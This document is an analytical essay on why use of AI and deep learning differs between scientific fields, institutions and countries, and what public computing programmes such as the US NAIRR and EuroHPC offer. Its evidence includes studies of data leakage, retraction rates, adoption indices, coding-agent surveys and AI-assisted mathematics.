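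Suppose a group wants to train a network to tell from an image of a tumour whether the tumour carries a certain mutation. The group has 100 images from each of ten patients, five with the mutation and five without. It trains the network on 800 images chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. Almost certainly, every patient has images in both sets. The network can then learn to recognise each patient's tissue and give the label it was trained on for that patient, without learning anything about the mutation. It might be right 95% of the time in the test but only 50% of the time on new patients, which is no better than chance. The group could have avoided this by keeping all images of the test patients out of the training set.

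Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real study of tissue images with this flaw. They also describe another study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A doctor who knows a patient takes these drugs doesn't need the prediction.

Their survey found 22 papers that had reported leakage, affecting 294 studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's updated list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 studies in 30 fields. One review of molecular biology found problems in 42 of 59 papers, and one of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

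These numbers can't be used to rank fields by leakage, because they depend on where reviewers looked. The true total is probably much higher, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The survey also covers all machine learning, including methods much simpler than deep networks. A model with leakage may still be useful. But Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four political science papers in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correcting the leakage, they found no substantial difference.

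### Are AI papers less reliable?

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong or fraudulent, so retraction rates might show whether AI research is less reliable. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared the retraction rates of papers that use AI and papers that use other methods, adjusting for publication type, language and period.

| Area | Where AI papers have the higher retraction rate |
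|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | All fields, with the widest gap in education |
| Health sciences | All fields except veterinary science |
| Life sciences | 6 of 10 fields; molecular biology is among the exceptions |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4 of 17 fields, including physics and Earth science |

Apart from veterinary science, dentistry had the smallest gap in retraction rates in the health sciences, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 papers using other methods. The rate for AI papers was still about twice as high, but more than 99.9% of them had not been retracted.

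Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that fields that develop AI methods have fewer problems than fields that only use them. Another possible explanation for the retractions is paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless papers. AI papers may suit them because they can download a public dataset and run a standard model without doing an experiment. The study doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, retractions are better evidence about fraud than about whether honest scientists should use deep learning.

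It also doesn't adjust for country. AI makes up the largest share of research in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, and if journals retract more papers of every kind from some of these countries, AI papers will look worse. AI papers also attract more readers, who may spot more errors. However, the gaps were larger among papers with at least one citation, so extra attention probably doesn't fully explain them.

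The mixed results give natural scientists little reason to avoid AI. Retractions also miss most of the errors that matter here, since journals rarely retract a paper just for using a weak baseline.

### The case for unmet need

Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, tried to measure how much each field could gain from AI. They analysed the titles of 74.6 million publications in 19 disciplines and 292 smaller fields, along with 7.1 million US patents.

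A program extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from the titles. Pairs in the titles of AI papers and patents, such as "detect object", stand for what AI can do. Pairs in a field's titles stand for the tasks its scientists do. The more the two lists overlap, the higher the field's potential benefit. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), gives the formula, which amounts to

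*S* = Σ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ²

Here *t*ᵢ is the share of pair *i* among the field's tasks, and *c*ᵢ is its share among AI's capabilities. Suppose AI's capabilities are 50% "detect object", 30% "predict structure" and 20% "analyse data". A field whose tasks are 40% "predict structure" and 20% "analyse data" scores 0.42. A field whose only overlap is 10% "analyse data" scores 0.05. The real calculation also gives less weight to pairs that are common everywhere.

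Within biology, the subfield of biological systems scored highest. It includes computer modelling of processes in living things. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), AI was four times as likely to affect tasks there as in subfields such as horticulture or food science.

Whole disciplines differed much less in how much they could benefit from AI than in how much they used it. This is probably the study's best evidence of unmet need, because it suggests that disciplines which use little AI have many tasks that AI could do.

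Among the smaller fields, however, the ranking by potential benefit was almost the same as the ranking by actual use, with a correlation of 0.89. Fields that used little AI therefore mostly had little to gain, at least on this measure, as we would expect if scientists were choosing sensibly. But the agreement may be partly circular, because a biologist who starts using AI may write a title about "predicting structures" or "detecting cells", which also raises the field's potential score.

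Gao and Wang also found that papers mentioning AI were about 1.8 times as likely as others to be among the 5% most cited in their field and year. The advantage tended to be larger in fields that use AI less. These fields may have an unmet need for AI, or their scientists may so far have used it only on the problems where it helps most, in which case further AI papers would bring smaller gains.

### Teaching and inequality

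Gao and Wang examined 4.2 million course syllabuses to see whether universities prepare scientists to use AI. They calculated what share of each discipline's reading list was AI research. Disciplines that used more AI also taught more of it, but the relationship was weaker when computer science, mathematics and engineering were excluded. The correlation between teaching and use fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and the correlation between teaching and potential benefit fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

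They conclude that most disciplines teach too little AI for the benefits they could get. The correlations don't support so firm a conclusion. Only 14 disciplines remain, too few for either correlation to be statistically significant. A weak correlation also shows only a mismatch, so some disciplines could be teaching more AI than they need. Reading lists also leave out workshops and online courses, where many scientists learn practical skills.

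Disciplines with more women had lower scores for both use (correlation −0.56) and potential benefit (−0.59). The pattern was stronger for under-represented ethnic groups (−0.73 and −0.71), and especially clear for Black scientists. The paper reports that their average scores were 78% and 86% "less" than those of white scientists. This should probably read 78% and 86% as high, because a gap that wide would require nearly all Black scientists to work in the lowest-scoring disciplines.

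These averages are calculated by discipline, so a woman and a man in physics get the same score. They therefore can't show that women in physics use less AI. In a separate analysis of careers, Gao and Wang found that women and under-represented minorities gained less in citations when they started doing AI research.

If developers have mostly built AI for tasks common in male-dominated disciplines, that could explain the low potential scores of other disciplines. Scientists in those disciplines would be right not to use the existing tools, but they may still need tools that nobody has built.

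### What the index misses

AI doesn't necessarily do a matching task well. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test, adding two numbers worked better for pairs of genes than neural networks did, even though "predict effect" sounds like an ideal task for a neural network. The index doesn't cover accuracy, cost or simpler alternatives, so it can suggest where to look for unmet need but can't confirm it.

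It is also out of date, because the data end in 2019, before AlphaFold 2 and most foundation models, as Gao and Wang acknowledge. AI can now do many things that hardly appeared in the titles of AI papers then, such as writing working software. Horticulture may have ranked low in 2019 and still have plenty to gain today, for instance from models that recognise plant diseases in photographs.

### A test for any field

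Because the answer varies so much between problems, it makes sense to start with a particular task and ask four questions:

1. What would scientists do with faster or more accurate results?
2. Does deep learning beat the best existing method on new data, at equal accuracy or equal running time and without leakage?
3. Is the improvement worth the full cost, including labelling, training, checking and the harm from errors?
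4. If so, why aren't scientists using it?

Low use is a sound choice if the answer to the second or third question is no. It is an unmet need if both answers are yes and scientists lack, for example, a GPU, training or knowledge that the tool exists. If nobody has made a fair comparison, low use doesn't show which it is, and a small trial would be more sensible than a large programme.

A British ecologist who sorts 100,000 camera-trap photographs by hand probably has an unmet need, because an open-weight model such as DeepFaune could sort most of them. An ecologist who studies how soil fungi exchange nutrients has no use for that model, and a physicist who needs 200 fluid simulations can keep using the standard solver.

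Unusual gene interactions are a harder case because biologists would benefit from predicting them, but no available model does so reliably. Courses and free computing time would therefore help little, though better experimental data and better models might help. McGreivy and Hakim propose that funders pay scientists to set challenges for AI researchers. These would be problems that the field agrees are worth solving, that have checkable answers, and that standard methods can't solve without great effort.

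## Do general language models and AI agents even out the differences?

Most of the models discussed so far do one job, so AlphaFold and DeepFaune are no use to a geologist. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language and can work on text or code in any subject. An AI agent is one of these models set up to carry out a task in many steps. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake. Brookings describes coding agents that produce documents as well as scripts for data collection and analysis.

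Agents could even out the differences between fields. Suppose the British ecologist with 100,000 photographs to sort can't program. An agent could find DeepFaune, install it, fine-tune it and measure its accuracy on images from other sites. The ecologist would no longer need special skills or an experienced colleague. Fields with no model of their own would benefit too, because a general model can read their papers, extract the measurements and write the analysis code.

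But the fields that are already ahead could also gain the most. Agents speed up work done on a computer, and fields differ in how much of their work that is. If an agent makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If *s* is 10, an economist who spends 80% of a project on such work would finish 3.6 times faster. An ecologist who spends 20% on it would finish only 1.2 times faster, so the gap between them would widen.

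The evidence so far fits neither idea very well. General models seem to be changing which fields are ahead more than they are closing the gaps between fields.

### Language models in papers up to 2024

Trišović and colleagues found that language models were the most-used kind of foundation model only in psychology, economics and linguistics. Much of the data in these fields is text. Language models made up 25% of all adoption, rising to 29% by 2024.

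Even this use is weak evidence about whether general models help people without special skills. The most-used language model in all three fields from 2019 to 2024 was BERT, which, unlike a chatbot, researchers have to write code to use and usually have to fine-tune.

Closed models, which run on a company's servers, are a better sign of the newer kind of use. Their unmodified use grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, or 143-fold in total, while that of open-weight models grew by 24% a year, or 1.9-fold in total. Much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters, which few laboratories could run themselves.

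However, closed models started from almost nothing. Trišović and colleagues estimate that by 2024 scientists had adopted models of that size fewer than 10,000 times in all. Open models also kept their lead. In 11 of 12 fields, their share of adoption since 2023 was at least as high as over the whole period from 2019 to 2024. Closed models could grow without reducing that share because some of the models scientists adopt are unreleased or poorly documented, and so count as neither open nor closed.

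### Help with writing

Many more scientists use language models to write than cite them as a method. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, analysed 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025 in 5,114 journals. Their main method treats the adjectives in a group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing:

observed frequency = α · (frequency in AI text) + (1 − α) · (frequency in human text)

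Here α is the share of AI text. If an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of the abstracts in a group, α is 20%. The real calculation finds the α that best fits all the adjectives together.

AI text increased in every domain after 2022, most of all in the physical sciences. It also grew faster in countries where English is not the main language, so AI may be reducing differences between countries more than differences between fields. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that the rise was especially large in physics, but He and Bu's physical sciences category also includes mathematics, engineering and computer science, which may account for much of the increase. *Quo Vadis?* estimates that AI-assisted writing in September 2024 was as high as 22% in computer science, lower in statistics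 and physics, and about 9% in mathematics.

None of this measures the use of AI as a research method. He and Bu can't tell whether a model wrote an abstract or only polished it, or whether it analysed the data. Disclosures don't help much either, because authors reported using AI for writing in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023.

### Chatbots have spread more evenly than agents

The most detailed surveys of scientists' AI use cover the social sciences. PolicyViz reports that 84% of 322 public-policy researchers had used an AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025), a survey of 433 authors, found that about a third used generative AI at least weekly, mostly for help with writing. Sociologists who described themselves as computational differed little from the rest, as we would expect if chatbots make technical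 skill less important.

Coding agents have spread much less evenly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey that 1,260 quantitative social scientists answered in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That second share was 39% in economics, 25% in political science, 6% in public health and 4% in education. The gaps between fields were mostly wider for agents than for AI in general.

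Use of coding agents also varied within fields. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them, and researchers with typically male names were about twice as likely as those with typically female names. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent most of these users had chosen, and it recruited participants by offering them access to its products. The percentages are therefore probably too high for social scientists in general. The differences between fields are more trustworthy, although few people from education or public health took part. Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than similar colleagues but had not submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic is now running an experiment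 that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should show more clearly whether using it makes researchers more productive.

*How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) covers a wider range of fields. In February 2026, about 2.1% of scientists with a linked profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used Claude Code. Economists and other social scientists again had the highest rates, up to 3.4%. But most people with GitHub profiles can already program, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents are reaching scientists who can't program.

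OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025. About 1.3 million people a week were sending them, including students and engineers as well as scientists.

The heaviest users also seem to hand over larger tasks. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* compares researchers in the top 20% of AI use in their field with the rest of that field. In the month to July 20, 2026, nearly 7% of the heavy users' requests were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for the others. This fits the idea that those already ahead gain most, although researchers with large computing tasks may have had more reason to use AI heavily.

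### Mathematics

Mathematics is not a natural science, but it is the clearest example of a field that went from lagging in AI use to leading it. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI adoption was growing exponentially in nearly every field by 2024, with mathematics as the main exception. Trišović and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of mathematics papers used foundation models that year, and the most-used model was ResNet-152, an image model. Most of these papers were probably about image processing or other applied problems. Few mathematicians used models to help prove theorems, because the available models were not good enough at it.

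For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March 1 and August 20 on arXiv, the main preprint server for the subject. They used a language model to search each paper for its authors' statements about using AI and to quote the evidence. They call a use substantive if AI assisted the research itself, for example by helping to construct a proof, formulate a problem or verify a result. Help with language, references or code doesn't count.

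The share of papers that disclosed any AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August, and the share with substantive use rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Authors may have become more willing to disclose AI use, but this can't easily explain the whole increase. Disclosed help with language and formatting grew 4.6-fold, while disclosed help with proofs grew more than tenfold. If nothing but willingness to disclose had changed, both would probably have grown by about the same factor.

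Use varied widely between branches of mathematics.

| Branch | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 20.3% | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Probability | 1,712 | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| Analysis of partial differential equations | 3,035 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Mathematical physics | 817 | 5.9% | 2.1% |
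| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 8.3% | 1.9% |

The branches closest to the natural sciences are at the bottom for substantive use. This is partly because numerical analysts often need code, and help with code doesn't count as substantive. But partial differential equations and mathematical physics also have the lowest rates in the table for disclosed use of any kind. All these mathematicians had access to the same general models, so sharing a tool evidently doesn't lead people to use it equally.

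### Company results and everyday use

The most famous results of 2026 came from AI companies. Jin and colleagues list several from before September. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which was nearly 80 years old. An unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that are simple and lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

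A company can use AI to solve one of a field's most famous problems while most people in the field still work much as before. In the months before the Navier–Stokes proof, only 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations, the branch that includes Navier–Stokes, reported substantive AI use. A mathematician at a university can't normally run 10,000 agents or use an unreleased model.

But everyday use can also produce major results. The papers with substantive AI use in Jin and colleagues' collection name 717 open problems and report fully resolving 510, proving 329 conjectures and disproving 181. Many authors used products that anyone could buy. One paper used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from 1973.

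These papers came from authors at 744 universities and similar institutions, and 84% of those authors appeared on only one of the papers, so a few enthusiasts don't account for the growth. But the United States and China together provided about two-thirds of the authors, after adjusting for the number of authors on each paper. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China had the most papers. These counts don't adjust for how many mathematicians each place has, so they can't show whether mathematicians elsewhere are less likely to use AI.

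Mathematicians also depend on companies much more than users of AlphaFold or ResNet do. Of the papers that disclosed AI use, 60% named an OpenAI system and 22% named an Anthropic system. Both companies keep the weights of their main models private.

### Why mathematics could move so fast

A model can usually work on a mathematical problem, such as a conjecture about graphs, without new measurements, instruments or fieldwork. Training data are also less of an obstacle, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of published mathematics.

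Mathematicians can also check an answer without doing an experiment. Language models often produce arguments that look right but contain a subtle gap. With Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer can check every step. This makes it practical to try many times. If each attempt has a probability *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

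1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability *q* = 0.1% of being correct, the chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts is correct is 95%. A computer that checks proofs can pick out the few correct attempts, while a biologist with 3,000 equally plausible hypotheses might need 3,000 experiments to test them.

Computer checking isn't essential, though. Only a quarter of the papers with substantive AI use (427 of 1,712) reported using AI for formalization or verification. In many of the others, mathematicians presumably checked the argument themselves, which still takes far less time than most experiments.

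Few natural sciences meet both conditions. Theoretical physics comes closest, because physicists can check a derivation on paper, but they still need measurements to find out whether the theory describes nature. A group that simulates fluids can compare a network's answer with a standard solver's, but to check a prediction, a chemist has to make the compound and an ecologist may have to wait until next spring. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives the need for laboratory work as the reason AI brought major gains to biology more slowly than to mathematics or physics.

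Test scores show a similar contrast, even for work done entirely on a computer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's best model scored 31% in January 2026 and 83% by July. OpenAI reports 98% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. On GeneBench Pro, a test of complex biological data analysis, the best score OpenAI reported in July was 31.5%. The two tests may not be equally hard, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but there was much more room for improvement in biology.

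### General models and protein design

Until recently, scientists in biology and chemistry mostly used general models alongside specialized ones. OpenAI's January report describes a language model planning the work and running the software, while specialized models predict structures and properties. Even OpenAI, in its earlier protein research, used a model it had trained on protein data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to them. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%)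 bound to their targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successful designs were for one target, and only one was for the hardest target.

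In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. This task was easier because the original antibodies already worked.

General models also did well in computer tests. In designing proteins around a fixed structural part, an internal OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 was much better than the specialized model DiffDock-L at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins (93% against 50%). However, the models may have memorized some test answers, and they are still weak at predicting a whole protein structure from a sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

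These results show that a general model can now do some of the work of specialized ones, but they come from a field with unusually good data and tools. Protein researchers could screen the designs with specialized models and quickly test in the laboratory which ones worked. An ecologist who studies soil fungi can ask the same general model for ideas or code, but has no equivalent of AlphaFold to filter the ideas and may need a season to test one. OpenAI still offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, alongside GPT-6.

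## What would fair access require, and what do public programmes provide?

A soil ecologist and a protein researcher can both use general language models, but they still do not have the same opportunities. Whether a government should address this difference depends on what it means by fair access and whose access it compares.

### Fair to whom?

A government could try to narrow the gaps between fields, institutions, countries or groups of scientists, but narrowing one gap can widen another. Suppose a government pays for 100 deep learning projects in physics. If the best-equipped universities win most of the money, physics catches up with biology, but physicists at small colleges fall further behind other physicists.

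Low use of deep learning in a field matters when scientists can't do work they have good reason to do, or when other people lose the benefits, such as farmers who would have had earlier warning of a crop disease. A field can't be wronged in the way a person can, so if fungal ecology uses little deep learning because its problems don't suit the method, nobody has been treated unfairly.

The case for fairness between institutions is easier to make, since two scientists with the same idea can have very different chances of pursuing it. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 US universities in the top category for research activity. The median was $6.1 million in states covered by EPSCoR, a federal programme for states with less research funding, and $14.9 million elsewhere. The comparison excludes smaller colleges, so the full gap is probably wider. Allen and Taufer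 accept that higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better research.

When one group of scientists uses AI less than another, the right remedy depends on the cause. If women use AI less than men mainly because they are less familiar with the tools, as the Max Planck survey suggests, introducing people to the tools would help more than buying GPUs.

### Where in the world scientists use AI

Which countries lead in using AI for research depends on whether one counts AI works per person or as a share of each country's output. Castro-Torres and colleagues assigned 77 million works from 2002 to 2024 to the country of the first author's institution. The number of works using AI per 100,000 people was highest in North America, northern and western Europe and Australia, and also high in countries with newer research systems, including Poland, China, Saudi Arabia and Iran. The share of a country's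 works that use AI was highest in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. India and its neighbours have a very high share but do not rank near the top per person.

The two figures are linked by a simple formula:

AI papers per person = papers per person × AI's share of papers

Suppose a rich country publishes 500 papers per 100,000 people and 3% of them use AI, which makes 15 AI papers. A poorer country that publishes 50 papers per 100,000 people, 6% of them using AI, has 3. The poorer country uses AI in twice the share of its papers but produces a fifth as many AI papers per person.

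Castro-Torres and colleagues infer that some countries in the belt are concentrating their resources on AI. That may be right, but two simpler explanations are possible. A country that publishes mostly engineering and computer science will have a high AI share even if its engineers use AI no more than engineers elsewhere. When a country published its papers also matters, because AI use was rare in 2005 and common in 2024. Suppose AI's share of papers in two countries was 1% until 2019 and 5% afterwards. If one country published half its papers after 2019, its average is 3%. If the other's research system grew quickly and it published 80% of its papers after 2019, its average is 4.2%, even though scientists in both countries used AI at the same rates.

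Sub-Saharan Africa has few AI papers per person, while high rates in the physical sciences and engineering have spread to virtually every other region. Some of this gap comes from publishing fewer papers of every kind, and counting only first authors leaves out Africans who contribute to projects led from elsewhere. But there is also direct evidence of worse conditions. Channing and Ghosh cite an estimate that African AI researchers wait six days for each round of an experiment that takes 30 minutes in the G7 countries. If a model needs 20 rounds to get working, that means four months instead of ten hours.

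The gap between countries is growing on at least one measure. Bianchini and colleagues found that AI publications have become much more unequally distributed between countries over the past decade, while overall research output has stayed about as concentrated or become slightly less so. China and the United States account for much of the growth.

### Equal use, equal opportunity or the highest return

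One possible goal is for different fields or countries to use AI equally often. The best argument for this is that people can count use but not opportunity, and an institution can always claim that its scientists had every opportunity and just weren't interested. Gaps may also last longer than their causes. Scientists mostly seem to take up AI when they know someone who has used it, so a field that starts late may stay behind even after good tools appear. A deliberate push towards equal use could break that pattern.

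Equal use of deep learning is not worth much in itself. It would mean pushing physicists to use deep learning when their standard solvers are faster, and geneticists to use it when their additive formula is more accurate. If the aim were also for AI to have the same share of research in every country, the countries most in need of help would include several of the richest and Algeria would need none, which few people who worry about inequality would accept.

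A second goal is equal opportunity, which means any scientist with a suitable problem can try the tools, wherever they work. This lets the people who know the problem choose the method. It fits the view of Allen and Taufer, who want researchers at every kind of institution to have a workable route into research without each institution having to run a multimillion-dollar operation.

Equal opportunity is hard to define. An open call for free GPU time gives everyone the same formal right to apply, but a biologist who has never trained a network can't say how many GPU hours the project needs, and a lecturer with a heavy teaching load may not have a week to find out. Allen and Taufer point out that a university with staff to help write proposals wins more money, which pays for more staff. Making opportunities equal would mean paying for training, data and time as well as computers, and it isn't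 obvious where to stop.

The remaining option is to support whatever work has the highest expected return. Science produces knowledge that other people can use, so it may not matter much who does the work. Biologists in every country can run AlphaFold, though very few of them could have built it. On this view, a government that spread the same money thinly for fairness would leave everyone worse off, including scientists in poor countries.

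But nobody can predict returns very well, so panels usually rely on a good track record instead, which favours people who already had resources. Bianchini and colleagues also worry that research on local or regional problems will lose out if it doesn't match the interests of better-equipped laboratories. A model for cassava diseases might have a very high return for African farmers and still look unimpressive to a panel that counts citations.

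Aiming for the highest return also doesn't always mean backing the strongest laboratories. What matters is how much an *extra* GPU hour achieves. Suppose a laboratory's output is

output = *k* · √*x*

where *x* is its GPU hours and *k* is how productive it is. A laboratory with 10,000 hours that gets 1,000 more gains 4.9*k*. A laboratory with 100 hours that gets the same 1,000 gains 23.2*k*. The larger laboratory would have to be almost five times as productive to make better use of them. The square root is only an illustration, but Chen and colleagues' study of language-technology papers, in which ten times the GPU capability went with a small rise in citations, suggests that returns do diminish.

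The argument for spreading computing resources widely fails when a project needs a minimum amount to work at all. If training a foundation model takes 100,000 GPU hours, giving 1,000 hours each to 100 laboratories produces no foundation model. The argument is therefore strong for fine-tuning and running models, which is what most natural scientists want to do, but weak for building large ones. A sensible programme would give small amounts to almost anyone who asks and make people compete for large amounts.

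### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a programme built largely on the idea of equal opportunity. It gives scientists and teachers free use of computers, datasets, models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organisations as partners, and most of them contribute their own resources.

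According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), NAIRR's organisers promise equal access regardless of an applicant's field, funding or type of institution. Users must work at an eligible US organisation, but most resources don't require US citizenship. Projects must involve AI, and teams must publish what they produce. In January 2026, scientists and teachers could apply in four ways.

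| Type of project | Purpose | What the applicant writes | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Trying out one resource and estimating needs | Online form and an optional single page; review within two weeks | Up to 3 months |
| Research | Most research projects | Up to three pages; decision within three months | 12 months |
| Classroom | University courses and short training | Up to three pages | Length of the course |
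| Deep partnership | Close work with one of the partners | Similar to research | Varies |

The publicly funded systems that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 data-centre GPUs of the H100 generation, which are several times faster than most university cards. Some of these systems also serve other programmes. This is plenty for thousands of fine-tuning jobs, but it would not be enough if many teams wanted to train large models from scratch.

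Reviewers consider whether a project is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the resource and has relevant knowledge and experience. These criteria are reasonable for an expensive machine, but they disadvantage scientists whose main obstacle is a lack of skills. One common mistake that Dahan and colleagues list is failing to show that the team has worked at a similar scale before. The start-up projects address this problem well, because a biologist can use one to get the experience that a larger request needs.

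None of the criteria favours fields that use little deep learning. The organisers have also changed which subjects they give priority. In 2024 these included health, agriculture, manufacturing, and the Earth and environment, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre (ALCF). By January 2026 the priorities were only general aims, such as combining simulations with AI or building open-source models. Scientists from other fields could apply under either list, but reviewers would consider them "secondarily".

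NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports totals of more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students but doesn't break them down by field. It describes five projects. Two apply AI to other subjects: a model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million captioned images, and one that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. The other three study AI itself. Five examples chosen for publicity are weak evidence about the whole programme, but they raise the question of how much of NAIRR's computing goes to natural scientists and how much to AI researchers, who probably find applying easier.

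Demand exceeded supply from the start. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first open call brought more than 150 requests. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, NSF's director said reviewers had approved of 50 projects but there weren't enough resources for them all. If these figures describe the same call, the 35 projects that received resources were fewer than a quarter of those that applied.

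By September 2026, NAIRR had served about 900 research teams and educators, and NSF was turning the pilot into a permanent service. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will build a single national website for applications, connect computers with datasets and models, train users, and find out what stops people from using AI. The award pays for running the service, so agencies and companies still have to provide the GPUs. NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law, though MeriTalk reported in September that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to give it one.

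An older NSF programme, ACCESS, is even more open. Its *Allocations Policies* allow any US-based researcher from graduate student upwards to lead a project, in any field and with funding from any source. Reviewers examine larger requests more closely. This comes close to giving small amounts of computing time freely and making researchers compete for large ones. Researchers at more than 2,000 institutions have used ACCESS, although the top research universities still use most of the computing time on national resources. The NSF award that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027.

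### The Department of Energy's programmes

The US Department of Energy concentrates its resources much more. Its INCITE programme allocates 60% of the available time on the most powerful supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. This year 75 projects share that 60% (OLCF, 2026), so the average project gets 0.8% of the available time. Some calculations need at least that much. The programme is for specialists, and a biologist who wants to outline objects in images has no reason to apply.

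The Genesis Mission is a White House initiative, which the Department of Energy helps lead, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293 million of AI research in science. Allen and Taufer report that the first deadline came about six weeks later and that applicants faced potentially complicated agreements between partners. Universities with an existing team and a grants office could manage this, but a chemist who first had to find an AI specialist and then persuade a company or a national laboratory to join probably could not.

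The short deadline may be justified if speed is the goal, but it also selects for something other than good ideas. Bruch quotes the operations centre's deputy director, who links NAIRR to the Genesis Mission on the grounds that NAIRR gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training. In practice, the two programmes serve different people. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) describes a similar division, in which NAIRR serves researchers broadly and FASST, an earlier Department of Energy plan, serves the department's own scientific and national security work.

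Free GPUs are of limited use to scientists who have no grant to pay someone to run them, and ordinary grants have become harder to win. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. It has also stopped inviting applications to a scheme that helped early-career computing researchers at less research-intensive universities.

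### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union has spent more on shared computers. Bianchini and colleagues put the budget of EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. In October 2025 the European Commission added a Strategy for AI in Science, along with plans for RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, to pool computing, data and expertise. Bianchini and colleagues say the strategy is meant to speed up the use of AI while reducing inequality, through shared computers and centres that support academics and institutions with few resources. They think computers alone won't be enough, and call for training at every career stage and more joint projects between leading and less established institutions.

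EuroHPC also runs AI Factories, centres that offer computing and support to AI users. *Two Years In*, by the nonprofit NAIRR partner OpenMined, counts 19 sites across Europe. It reports that the United Kingdom began accepting proposals in July 2025 for its own AI Research Resource, which offers time on supercomputers.

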